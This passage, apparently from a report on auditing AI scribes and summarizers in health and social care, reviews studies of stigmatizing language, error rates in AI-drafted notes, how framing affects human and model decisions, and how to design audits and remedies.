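Listed terms appeared in 14,207 draft sections (21.4 percent) and 15,910 signed sections (24.0 percent). Between draft and signature, 4,074 sections gained terms and 2,371 lost them, a difference too large to attribute to chance (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). The number of listed terms rose by 16 percent, from 19,877 to 23,116, while sections grew by only 2 percent on average, so added length alone doesn't explain the increase.

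Most of the added terms were in either the note's history of the illness or its assessment and plan. The share of assessment and plan sections with a listed term rose from 18.1 to 21.9 percent. Doctors give their own opinions in this section, so an increase there is unsurprising.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians' editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language, which is correct for the listed words. But clean sections were less likely to gain a term (7.8 percent did) than flagged sections were to lose all of theirs (16.7 percent did). Additions outnumbered removals because there were nearly four times as many clean sections as flagged ones.

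### Did the clinicians add stigma?

The word counts suggest a less alarming explanation for much of the increase:

| Term | In drafts | In signed sections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "states" | 360 | 1,674 | +1,314 |
| "apparently" | 38 at most | 1,148 | at least +1,110 |
| "declined" | 1,222 | 1,639 | +417 |
| "uncontrolled" | 577 | 883 | +306 |
| "believes" | 3,440 | 3,251 | −189 |
| "control" | 6,935 | 6,404 | −531 |
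| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 | +3,239 |

The growth in "states" and "apparently" equals about three-quarters of the total increase. "Patient states" is a standard way to begin a medical history, and many doctors may type it out of habit. "Apparently" is more worrying because doctors can use it to cast doubt on what a patient says, though they can also use it about a test result they haven't seen. The hedging study found that doctors at these clinics tended to make drafts more cautious in general. For example, they changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times. Among the sections where they altered such words, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 became more certain.

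The conclusion could depend on the words "states" and "apparently," which clinicians added 2,029 times. If 77 percent of those additions were in sections with no listed term in the draft, as was true of additions overall, about 1,560 were in such sections. Sections that gained terms outnumber those that lost them by 1,703. Taking the two words off the list might remove most of that difference, though some of the sections that gained one of them probably gained another listed term as well.

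Some edits may have restored facts that the draft left out. If a patient turned down a vaccine and the draft didn't mention it, a doctor who adds "declined" makes the note more complete. The researchers didn't have the recordings, so they couldn't tell such corrections from new judgments. Clinicians may also have moved sentences between sections, and the researchers would then have counted the same word as removed from one section and added to another.

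Excluding empty sections could matter more than any of this. If clinicians emptied them because they disliked the drafts, the study left out their most thorough edits. If the overall rate of 21.4 percent applied to these 32,034 drafts, about 6,900 of them contained listed terms, four times the excess of 1,703. But clinicians may have rewritten that material elsewhere in the note, perhaps in the same words.

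Some additions look like criticism of the patient. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They also added "angry" (14 times), "unreliable" (13), "adamant" (12) and "poor historian" (11). These numbers are small for 66,297 sections, but any one of these additions could harm the patient it describes.

The study therefore gives good evidence that clinicians added more listed words to the notes than they removed, but weak evidence that they made the notes more stigmatizing. It doesn't compare these notes with the ones clinicians wrote before they had the scribes, which may have contained more such language than either version. It also has no data on patients' race, sex, age or insurance, so it can't show bias against any group. A follow-up could answer most of these questions by having people judge the wording of a few hundred changed sections before giving them the recording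 and the patient's group.

### How much a human check catches

Organizations rely on a professional to check every draft, but the Irvine results can't show how well that check works, because a doctor who leaves "blood pressure control" in a note hasn't missed an error. A better test is to count definite errors before and after the check.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a study from before AI scribes, tracked errors in doctors' dictated notes from the speech recognition draft to the signed version. In 75 discharge summaries, speech recognition left 3,892 errors. Professional transcriptionists, whose job is to check the text against the recording, reduced them to 195. After the doctors reviewed and signed the summaries, 163 errors remained. The doctors did better with 83 office notes, reducing 128 errors to 53. Notes written by an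 AI scribe don't go through a transcriptionist, so the doctor has to catch all the errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes. Two AI models then tried to refute each suspected error, and at least one error survived in 31.3 percent of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were by telephone. The scribes had no access to patient records, which they might have in a hospital, but even excluding errors that a record could have prevented, the figure was 24.8 percent.

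When Fox's team gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of errors it confirmed in a sample of suspected errors rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. An audit of human checking should apply one standard to drafts and signed records, and the people or models counting errors shouldn't know which they are reviewing. Otherwise a change in the standard could look like an improvement in the notes.

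A doctor who reads a draft carefully should notice if it records an examination that never happened. Omissions are harder to catch because, as Anderson's team points out, the doctor has to recall what is missing. If a draft of Mrs. Hale's assessment leaves out the hour she spent on the floor, the rest can still read well. Checking is therefore weakest against omissions, which did much of the damage in Gemma's summaries of women.

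The amount of editing also varies widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. On average, individual physicians changed between 1.9 and 69.3 percent of the words, with a median of 9.0 percent. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a group of 28 Irvine clinicians, 13.5 percent of the total, who seemed to restructure their drafts completely. A few people like these can produce a large share of a study's edits. Social workers' reviewing habits also vary, from a two-minute look to a check of every line.

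The share of words changed is still a poor measure of how carefully a physician reviewed a note, because changing 2 percent may correct the only sentence that mattered, and changing 60 percent may only reflect a preference for shorter paragraphs.

Social workers' corrections can also create bias that the tool didn't have. Suppose a tool plays down a serious need in 10 percent of drafts for both men and women. If social workers correct 60 percent of these errors for men but only 40 percent for women, the error remains in 4 percent of men's signed records and 6 percent of women's. An audit of the drafts alone would miss this difference.

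An organization can measure this directly by planting errors. The auditor takes a draft record of a practice interview, removes one important fact and adds one slanted phrase. Staff watch a recording of the interview, then correct the draft. Half of them get a version about a man and half a version about a woman. The results show what share of each kind of error staff catch, and whether that share differs between the two versions. The practice drafts have to stay out of the live system.

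### Copied text and lasting labels

The wording of a signed record can reappear in later records, because clinicians copy a great deal from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined more than 104 million notes and found that 50.1 percent of the words duplicated earlier text. About half of the duplicated text came from other authors. At another medical center, *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that the redundant share of a typical outpatient note rose from 47.9 percent in 2009 to 58.8 percent in 2018.

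Copying carries mistakes along with the text. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied text in 173 notes by trainee doctors in an intensive care unit against test results, medication records and orders. They found 521 errors, and 86 percent of the notes had at least one. Notes with more copied text tended to have more outdated statements. Ten percent of the notes had a physical examination section copied entirely from another author. The study had only one reviewer, and the error rate may be lower elsewhere because intensive care patients change quickly.

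Judgments of people can persist in the same way. In the essay *Just my luck*, a hospital doctor describes a patient whose chart gave the impression that she was deliberately not taking her medication. Before they spoke, the doctor had also assumed that she was seeking drugs. The patient had stopped one drug because she didn't know it needed several weeks to work. The doctor then wrote the patient's reasons into the chart. This is a single case, but it shows how a label can influence someone who has never met the patient.

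Walker and colleagues found that stigmatizing labels clustered strongly by patient in the intensive care records they studied. If two patients were picked at random, the one with the higher rate of labels would typically have about seven times the rate of the other. Copying could produce this pattern, but so could differences in illness or behavior, or several clinicians independently forming the same opinion.

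An auditor can tell these explanations apart if the software records where text came from. Epic, the record system in Grattan's study, tracks whether each character in a note was typed, copied or filled in by a template. With that information, the auditor can find the first note that called someone "noncompliant," count the later notes where the word was copied, and see whether the patient's explanation was copied too. If later authors typed the word themselves, they may have reached the same opinion independently or taken it from the earlier note.

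### When one model summarizes another's text

Models usually reword the files they summarize, so a search for copied phrases can't follow a label through a summary. Almost no research follows a person's record through several rounds of AI summarization. The closest studies cover repeated translation, repeated paraphrasing, and a single summary of records that already contain AI text.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news story was originally about a truck driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell and wrecked a passing car. After 100 translations into Thai and back, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Translation through French distorted the text much less. A case file is unlikely to go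 through 100 rounds, and a summary drops material that a translation keeps, so these results can't predict error rates in care records.

A study of repeated paraphrasing of medical text is closer to the problem. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reword single sentences from X-ray reports, then to reword their own output, for five rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the sentences more certain than the original after one round, and 40 percent after five. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly rose for any model.

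In a care file, the same tendency could turn "possible alcohol misuse" into "alcohol misuse." It could also help someone by turning "reports severe pain" into "has severe pain." When the models rewrote whole X-ray reports instead of single sentences, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of the statements, so the rate for a full record might be much lower than 20 percent. The Irvine doctors tended to edit toward caution, so a file that alternates between AI drafts and human edits might drift less than one that only models rewrite.

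In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether a model repeats an AI's unsupported suggestion when it is already in the record. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions and had one model add a possible diagnosis that the patient's notes didn't mention. A second model then summarized the hospital stay. It repeated the diagnosis in 24.6 percent of cases when the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 percent when it was one that rarely does. Five other models repeated the diagnoses that often accompany the main illness at rates from 5.8 to 31.2 percent.

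Unlike the paraphrased X-ray sentences, these suggestions were almost always still described as "possible," but they could still do harm. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases judged that 14 contained an unsupported suggestion. The summaries repeated seven of those, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard scores for summary quality didn't change when a summary contained the false suggestion, so a hospital that relies on such scores wouldn't notice it.

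This was a single round, and Liu and colleagues say researchers still need to simulate several. A careless remark about someone's honesty might spread in a similar way, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Carrying the Irvine rates forward

The Irvine rates can be used to work out what repeated rounds might do. Assume that each new record starts from the last signed one, that the model passes the listed terms through unchanged, and that an editor then behaves as the Irvine clinicians did. The editor adds a term to 7.8 percent of clean sections and clears 16.7 percent of flagged ones. If *p* is the share of sections with a listed term, then after one more round it becomes

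$$p_{\text{next}} = 0.833\,p + 0.078\,(1 - p)$$

The first part is the flagged sections that stay flagged, and the second is the clean sections that gain a term. Starting from the drafts' 21.4 percent, the share goes to 24.0, 25.9 and 27.4 percent over three rounds and reaches about 29 percent after five. It levels off near 32 percent, where gains and losses balance:

$$\frac{0.078}{0.078 + 0.167} = 0.32$$

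The starting point doesn't affect that final level. A set of records that began at 60 percent would fall toward 32 percent, because the editors would have many flagged sections to clear and few clean ones to add to. The rates themselves matter a great deal:

| Change to the assumptions | Where the share levels off |
|---|---|
| None (the Irvine rates) | 32 percent |
| People copy old text without reading it, so only 5 percent of flagged sections lose their terms | 61 percent |
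| Without the additions of "states" and "apparently," as many sections lose terms as gain them | 21 percent |
| The next model rewords the text and clears half of the flagged sections | 13 percent |

The calculation also treats every section as equally likely to gain a term. If the terms keep appearing in the same patients' files, as Walker's data suggest, most files may contain none while a few accumulate many. The calculation also counts only the latest version of each section, but a real file keeps the old ones too. If each of four notes independently had a 24 percent chance of containing a listed term, someone who read all four would have a 67 percent chance of seeing at least one.

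These figures are not forecasts, because the Irvine rates describe one edit of a fresh draft and the word list contains many harmless terms. The formula is more useful for comparing groups. Suppose the drafts for two groups both start at 21.4 percent, but editors add terms to 10 percent of one group's clean sections and 6 percent of the other's. After one round, the gap is about 3 percentage points. If the same editing habits continue, it grows to 11. An audit of only the first drafts would show no gap, and an audit of only the first signed records would show less than a third of the eventual gap.

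## Testing whether framing changes decisions

If a tool leaves more out of women's care summaries than men's, women lose care only if the managers who read the summaries decide differently as a result. A reader test measures this by randomly assigning readers to differently framed versions of the same record and comparing their decisions.

### Setting up the test

The summaries should be pairs from the audit, picked at random and shown as the manager would receive them, after any editing. Choosing the pairs that differ most would exaggerate the harm, and writing new ones would not test the tool's own wording.

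Two summaries from a gender swap differ both in their wording and in the gender of the person they describe. If managers give Mr. Hale more help than Mrs. Hale, the cause could be the summaries or the managers' own bias. The auditor can separate these by changing the names and pronouns in both texts, which makes four versions. Here are invented results, in average hours of home care a week:

| | Presented as Mrs. Hale | Presented as Mr. Hale |
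|---|---|---|
| **Text the tool wrote about the woman** | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| **Text the tool wrote about the man** | 10.0 | 10.4 |

The managers give three more hours when they read the man's text, whether the person described is a man or a woman, so Mrs. Hale gets three fewer hours because of the framing. They also give a man 0.4 hours more than a woman on the same text. That gap comes from the managers themselves and would remain if the council stopped using the tool.

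A computer assigns each manager one version of each case, because a manager who saw two versions would guess the purpose of the test and might make her answers match. Managers record their decisions on the form they use at work, because its eligibility rules may lead two managers to the same decision despite different wording. A questionnaire about their impressions would not show whether the rules have this effect.

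A difference in hours doesn't show which summary led to the right decision. To judge that, a panel of experienced staff can read the full source of each case beforehand and agree on the hours the person needs. If the panel settles on seven for Mrs. Hale, the summary about the man is the misleading one.

### When readers can open the source

Organizations often defend a summary by saying that the reader can check the original. The auditor can test this defense by giving half the readers the summary alone and the other half the summary with the transcript or full notes a click away. A smaller group that gets only the source shows what readers would decide without the tool.

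The software should log who opens the source and for how long, but the main comparison has to be between the groups as the computer assigned them. Readers who choose to open the source are probably more careful or have noticed something odd, so comparing them with the others would overstate how protective access is.

Most managers would read everything if they had an hour for each case, but hardly any could in two minutes, so the test should match their normal time pressure. The auditor should use work logs to set the time allowed per case and mix the test cases into a queue of normal length.

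There is little evidence on how professionals use a summary when they also have the source. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, a 2026 study of health professionals who work on cardiac risk, participants looked at patients' data with and without an AI summary. They described the summary as an anchor for exploring the data, and one said it saved them from having to summarize the data in their head. They rated their workload about 3.9 points lower with the summary, a difference that chance could explain. Starting from a summary is useful if it directs the reader to the right information, but a reader who starts from "managing well at home" may look in the transcript for signs of coping. One participant wanted summaries to focus on a patient's inactive days rather than active ones, which is a request for a particular framing.

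The order in which people read the two texts may also matter. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment that showed shoppers product reviews and AI summaries of them in stages, to compare the influence of each, including when the two conflicted. An auditor could adapt this design by having some managers record a provisional decision after reading the summary and a final one after reading the source. If the final decisions still differ between versions of the summary, reading the source hasn't removed the effect of the framing.

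### Why asking readers is weak evidence

Asking managers whether the wording influenced them, much as the Home Office asked its caseworkers about the asylum summaries, would be cheaper but less reliable. Each manager has read only one summary and can't know what she would have decided after reading the other. She also can't report the influence of a fall that the summary left out. Even if she notices a slant, it may still affect her decision, as the sickle cell experiment suggests.

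After the decision, it is more useful to ask managers which facts they relied on. If managers who read the man's text often mention the hour on the floor and those who read the woman's text never do, the auditor has a likely explanation for the difference in hours.

### How many readers, and which cases

Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 readers per version if each decides one case. Few councils have that many managers. If each manager decides several cases, half in each version, her general generosity or strictness cancels out and the number falls to about

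$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 4(1-\rho)}{m d^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of readers, *m* is the number of cases each one decides, *d* is the effect in standard deviations, and *ρ* is the share of variation due to some readers being more generous than others. The 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 used for 80 percent power. If *ρ* is 0.3, the test needs about 140 readers with four cases each or 70 with eight.

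Adding more managers can't make up for a narrow choice of cases. If all 70 managers decide the same eight cases, the auditor learns little about decisions on people whose circumstances differ from those eight people's. The auditor can instead draw on 40 or more pairs and give each manager a random selection.

An auditor needs far more readers to test whether access to the source reduces the effect than to detect the effect itself. If access halves an effect of 0.2, the auditor has to detect a difference of 0.1 between two groups, which takes about 16 times as many readers, or 1,100 with eight cases each. A single council should test only the arrangement its managers have. Councils that use the same tool could pool their managers to compare arrangements.

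Nobody should put a deliberately worse summary into a live case, because the person could lose care. Closed cases with the identifying details changed are safer. The managers should know that they are taking part in research, though the auditor may have to wait until afterward to explain the exact comparison. Their employer shouldn't see individual results. The council should agree in advance to reopen any closed case in which the panel thinks the person got too little help. In live cases, an auditor can randomly add a checklist of facts to some summaries, since people whose summaries don't include one still get the usual service.

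### What experiments have tested so far

No published experiment in any sector appears to have given professionals differently framed AI summaries of a person and compared their decisions. Nor does anyone seem to have tested the whole process, from a biased summary through editing to a real decision. The Home Office's pilot involved real decisions, but experts had removed the faulty summaries and nobody varied the framing of the rest.

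The closest evidence comes from a study of the public. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 2,004 participants viewed mock search pages on four debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Participants who saw a summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support toward its position. The size of the shift depended on how familiar they were with the issue and how much they trusted AI.

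A manager has to follow rules and answer for the result, so she might be harder to sway than someone browsing search results. But she may know nothing about Mrs. Hale except what the summary contains, whereas people usually bring some opinion to a public debate. The trial makes it plausible that framing affects managers, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

### Language models as readers

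Software increasingly reads records too, for example to summarize a chart or suggest how urgent a referral is. Huang and colleagues ran the most complete test of how wording affects a model's decisions, using pairs of neutral and stigmatizing phrases from this experiment.

Clinicians wrote a neutral note about an invented patient for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain. They also wrote 21 stigmatizing replacements for each note, seven each for doubt, blame and disparagement. The test used 15 texts per condition:

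- **Neutral:** the original note.
- **One type of language:** 1, 4 or 7 phrases of doubt, blame or disparagement, which makes nine texts.
- **Mixed types:** 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 phrases.

Each text came in 128 versions with different names, ages, genders and races. All the sickle cell patients were Black, and their versions varied in sexual orientation instead of race. Each model received 1,920 queries per condition, for 69,120 in total across the nine models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

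The models chose one of four treatments, in shuffled order, and each choice earned a score. Here is the scoring for two of the conditions:

| Score | Sickle cell pain | Knee pain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ketorolac, a painkiller that isn't an opioid | Continue the current plan |
| 50 | Morphine 4 mg or hydromorphone 1 mg, both opioids | An MRI scan or a referral to a surgeon |
| 100 | Hydromorphone 4 mg | The scan and the referral |

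Stigmatizing language moved all nine models toward less intensive treatment. A single sentence shifted their choices significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Language expressing doubt had the largest effect. The shift was smallest for the sickle cell patient and largest for the fibromyalgia patient, perhaps because no blood test or scan confirms fibromyalgia and the models had little other evidence. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were the most affected, and GLM-5.0 the least.

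The single-sentence result is the most relevant to AI-written records, because they are more likely to contain one mild phrase than 21 harsh ones. But the effects are changes in an average score. A drop of five points could mean that ten patients in 100 moved down one step or that five moved from the top option to the bottom, so the average alone doesn't show how many people would be treated differently.

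Huang's team also gave the models a ten-question scale designed to measure clinicians' attitudes. Every model's answers became more negative for every condition, and blame had the largest effect. The researchers conclude that the models' underlying representation of the patient has worsened, but the evidence does not establish this. One question is about how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a model that has just read "noncompliant" may simply be using the note to answer it. As with human readers, the models' decisions are better evidence than their answers to the scale.

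### How a tool can pass a swap test and still pass on bias

In Huang's experiment, the wording affected treatment far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did. A model like that could pass a demographic swap test and still treat groups unequally, because the test keeps the wording the same, while in real records the wording differs between groups.

Suppose a model recommends strong pain relief for 60 percent of patients, but for only 50 percent of those whose notes say "insists." It responds to the word in the same way for everyone. If the word is in the notes of 30 percent of patients with a history of addiction and 10 percent of other patients, the model recommends strong relief for 57 percent of the first group and 59 percent of the second:

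$$(0.30 - 0.10) \times 10 \text{ points} = 2 \text{ points}$$

Changing only the person's history in a test record would show no difference, because the word "insists" would be in both versions or in neither. The difference in wording comes from the people who wrote the notes, and the model turns it into a difference in treatment. An auditor therefore needs pairs of records that differ only in wording, pairs that differ only in the person's group, and a count of how often each group's records contain the wording.

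A summarizing tool can do the same thing without making a decision. If it copies "insists" whenever the word appears in someone's old notes, it treats groups equally in a swap test, but the next reader still gets a slanted record of some groups.

### How far to trust the result

Each condition in Huang's study has only one story. The 128 versions differ in details that, according to the study, barely affected the answers, and the temperature was 0, so many of the 1,920 queries were close to repeats. The test therefore provides a lot of data on those four notes but very little on how the effect varies among patients.

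The sickle cell note closely follows the one in the 2018 experiment on medical trainees, including the details about McDonald's and the bus token. Some models may have been trained on that paper and its conclusion, which could have made them more careful with this patient.

Several pairs, including the one about oxycodone, differ in more than tone. In the neutral fibromyalgia note, the patient is eager to try medication so that he can exercise, but in the stigmatizing one he refuses to try exercise unless he gets the drug. The cirrhosis patient "has remained abstinent from alcohol" in one version and "claims to" in the other, and a model could reasonably take "claims" as a sign that the doctor had grounds for doubt. An auditor would want to know the effect of a phrase that adds no information about the patient.

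The scoring treats more intervention as better, which is debatable for a knee scan or a large opioid dose. The study therefore shows that wording changes decisions, but not that it makes them worse. This is less of a problem where a pair does contain the same facts, because the same patient can't need both treatments, so at least one answer must be wrong.

Huang's team turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum for the main test. Letting the models reason at length reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Developers have since released newer models, so these effect sizes may not apply to the models hospitals use now, although hospitals may keep using old or cheap ones.

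The finding that wording outweighs demographics also needs qualifying. Huang's comparison set up to 21 changed phrases against changes to a few identifying details, in four stories. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models one set of symptoms (headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and changed only the patient's age and gender, with 30 runs of each combination. For young adults, the share sent to the emergency room differed enormously:

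| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 percent | 23.3 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7 percent | 96.7 percent |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 percent | 66.7 percent |

The gap disappeared at age 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with a pressure disorder that is more common in women of childbearing age, while for men they still considered a tumor or other growth. Unlike the word "insists," gender can be medically relevant here, but the models sent the women to less urgent care even though they rated the symptoms about equally severe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also in Huang's study, so demographics can seem to have almost no effect on a model's decisions in one set of cases and a strong effect on the same model's decisions in another.

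Other tests fall in between. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which models gave identical cases a less urgent score about 2.1 percent more often when the patient was a woman. The pain management audit found almost no effect of race or sex. Dropping demographic swaps would be a mistake, even if wording seems to matter more.

### Checking decisions against what happened to patients

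Two details can change a model's decisions about equally often but in opposite directions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested models on children's emergency cases and counted shifts toward less and more urgent care separately. For one model, saying that the family had stable housing changed 18.75 percent of decisions, nearly all toward less urgent care (18.18 percent of all decisions). Saying that the family was homeless or had unstable housing changed 18.18 percent, most of them toward more urgent care (15.62 percent of all decisions).

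Even the direction of a change in decisions doesn't show which decision was right. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues, whose triage study the pain management audit cites, got around this by using patients whose outcomes they knew. From emergency records at Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, they paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, although only one later deteriorated. Three open models then chose which patient in each pair to see first. Given neutral clinical information, all three chose the patient who later deteriorated far more often than chance.

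The researchers then added one of 18 kinds of detail to that patient's summary and made 221,556 comparisons, according to Alexander (2026) in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor shifted the model's choice to the healthier patient in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 percent. Stigmatizing versions of a detail always did more harm than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

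This is better evidence of harm than Huang's because it uses a known outcome instead of assuming that more treatment is better. Adding a patient's race caused no consistent harm, which also supports Huang's view that a model's decisions can stay steady across races and still respond to stigma. But the researchers added the label to the patient who was going to get worse, so moving that patient down was bound to be a mistake. The same label on the healthier patient might have led the model to the right choice. The 9.4 percent is the highest risk measured for a sick patient with the label, not the error rate for a whole waiting room.

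These wording pairs also mix facts with tone. One pair compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today." A patient who took heroin that day is in a different medical situation from one on stable treatment, and a triage nurse would want to know that. Some of the 1.4 to 7.1 points may come from these medical differences rather than from tone.

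### Testing the model that reads your records

An organization that uses a model to read its files can cheaply run a reader test on that model, with thousands of decisions instead of a few hundred. The results can't replace a test on people, because nothing shows that managers and models respond to the same phrases.

Even a harmless edit can change a close decision, so the auditor needs a control version with neutral rewording. Liu and colleagues used such controls when they added unsupported diagnoses to hospital records. In one of the pairs that a clinician reviewed, the summary of the control record already mentioned the condition, so the added diagnosis hadn't caused the mention. Random changes of this kind can't explain Huang's results, because the shifts went in the same direction for all nine models, but they could easily mislead a council that tests one model on a few records.

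Mentioning a topic at all can also affect a decision. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) compared positive and negative descriptions of the same details, and some details shifted the triage score either way. An auditor studying how a record describes addiction should therefore test a version that doesn't mention it, one that mentions it neutrally and one that describes it in stigmatizing terms.

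The record also has to leave the model something to decide. In a pilot for the pain management audit, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 60 to 100 percent of their answers. A test like that would find no bias because the models weren't assessing pain.

The test should use the exact setup the organization runs. In the same audit, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for a white man ranged from 6 to 93 percent across setups. On the audit's 50 clinician-written cases, Gemma 3 recommended it about 25 percentage points more often at full precision on a supplier's servers than as a compressed copy on a local computer.

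### Estimating how many people are affected

Once an audit has a result for each stage, it can multiply them to estimate how many people get a different decision. In this invented example, a council wants to know how many women a year lose funding for home care because its tool leaves out women's falls more often than men's:

| Input | Value | Plausible range | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
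| Women assessed in a year | 1,000 | | Measured from the council's records |
| Share whose source mentions a fall | 40 percent | 36 to 44 | Measured in a sample of sources |
| Extra chance that a draft leaves out the fall if the person is a woman | 10 points | 5 to 15 | Measured in the paired test |
| Share of these omissions that editing doesn't correct | 70 percent | 50 to 90 | Measured in practice interviews, assumed to hold in live work |
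| Drop in the chance of funding when the fall is missing | 15 points | 5 to 25 | Measured in the reader test |
| Share of that drop that would occur in real decisions | 80 percent | 50 to 100 | Assumed, since a manager can phone the social worker |

$$1{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.10 \times 0.70 \times 0.15 \times 0.80 = 3.4$$

About three women a year would lose funding because of the bias. If the ranges are 95 percent intervals and the errors are unrelated, the estimate runs from about one to seven. Most of that uncertainty comes from the reader test, so a council with money for more research should spend it on more readers and cases.

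Three refusals among 1,000 assessments would not stand out in a council's own figures. But 85 local authorities were using the same transcription tool in 2025, and the same bias across 85 councils of this size would affect nearly 290 women a year.

The estimate covers only the difference between women and men. If the drafts omit 20 percent of men's falls and 30 percent of women's, the same calculation using the full 30 percent gives ten women a year who lose funding because of a missing fall. Lowering the women's rate to 20 percent would help three of them. The other seven would still lose funding because of omissions that affect men too, and an audit that reports only bias would not count them.

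Multiplying averages can mislead if the stages are connected. The tool may tend to drop a fall when the source contains more serious problems, for which a manager would fund care anyway. The real number would then be smaller than three. It would be larger if social workers miss most of the omissions in the cases where the fall decides the outcome. The auditor can check by sending the same summaries through every stage, so that social workers edit the tool's drafts and the managers in the reader test read the edited versions.

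Testing this on a random sample of cases would be impractical, because three or four changed decisions in 1,000 is a difference of about a third of a percentage point, and detecting it would take roughly 350,000 decisions on each version. If the auditor uses only records where the tool left out a fall and the social worker didn't restore it, the expected difference is 15 percentage points, and about 175 decisions on each version are enough.

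## Correcting the tool and checking that it worked

A council that finds its tool omits falls from women's summaries can replace the model, change its instructions, help social workers catch the omissions, or train the people who write and read the records. It should try these in roughly that order, because a better draft protects people even when nobody notices the fault. The evidence for every remedy is thin, and little of it comes from live records.

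### A different model or different instructions

LSE reported that Gemma's summaries of London care records played down women's needs, while Llama 3's summaries of the same records didn't. A council using Gemma could therefore have removed that bias by switching to Llama 3. No other remedy has such direct evidence from care records. But a replacement model could treat another group worse or leave more out of everyone's summaries, so it has to go through the whole audit.

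Changing the prompt takes fewer resources. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a test of 14 models on 60 prompts about alcohol and drug use. Physicians found stigmatizing language in 35.4 percent of the ordinary answers and in 6.3 percent after the researchers changed the prompts to discourage it. The hospital group calls this an 88 percent reduction in likelihood, which matches the fall in the odds, but the share of answers containing stigmatizing language fell by 82 percent.

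Those models were answering questions, and a case file may already be full of words like "addict." *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review that discusses the same research, reports that models used such labels particularly when the user's own text contained them. It also describes the improvement from better prompts as inconsistent and sensitive to wording. Longer answers were more likely to contain stigmatizing language, so a council could lower its count of stigmatizing terms just by asking for shorter summaries, though those summaries would leave more out.

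Mrs. Hale needed the tool to have an instruction like "State every task the person cannot do or does with pain, how often, and why." An instruction to avoid stigma wouldn't have helped her, because her summary contained no harsh words. A template with a required heading for falls would be stricter than either instruction, because a social worker can easily see an empty heading. However, the model might fill it with a fall that nobody mentioned. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such instructions in a live care system.

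Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, searched 15 million notes from New York City's public hospitals for nine terms, such as "combative" and "unmotivated," and found at least one in 0.6 percent of them. The hospitals are now piloting neutral terms in screening forms and common templates for notes that people write, for example by replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse." They have published no results yet. They plan to track progress with a quick word search, but the published search left out terms for specific diseases and wording built into templates. Unless they extend the list, the search can't detect the change they are making.

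### Links and flags for the editor

Software can make any faults left in the draft easier to catch. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested summaries in which clicking any sentence opens the original note and highlights the sentence that matches it best. The 46 clinicians who tried this on invented patients gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The study didn't measure whether they caught more errors, and one of its authors works for a supplier.

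Such links help less with framing than with invented facts. The software marks a summary sentence as verified if it is similar enough to a source sentence, so "She refuses to bathe" might pass as a match for "I won't have a bath on my own now." If the summary leaves out a fall, there is no sentence about it to click on. A supplier could also run the matching in reverse and list the source passages that no summary sentence matches, which would show the social worker that Mrs. Hale spent an hour on the floor.

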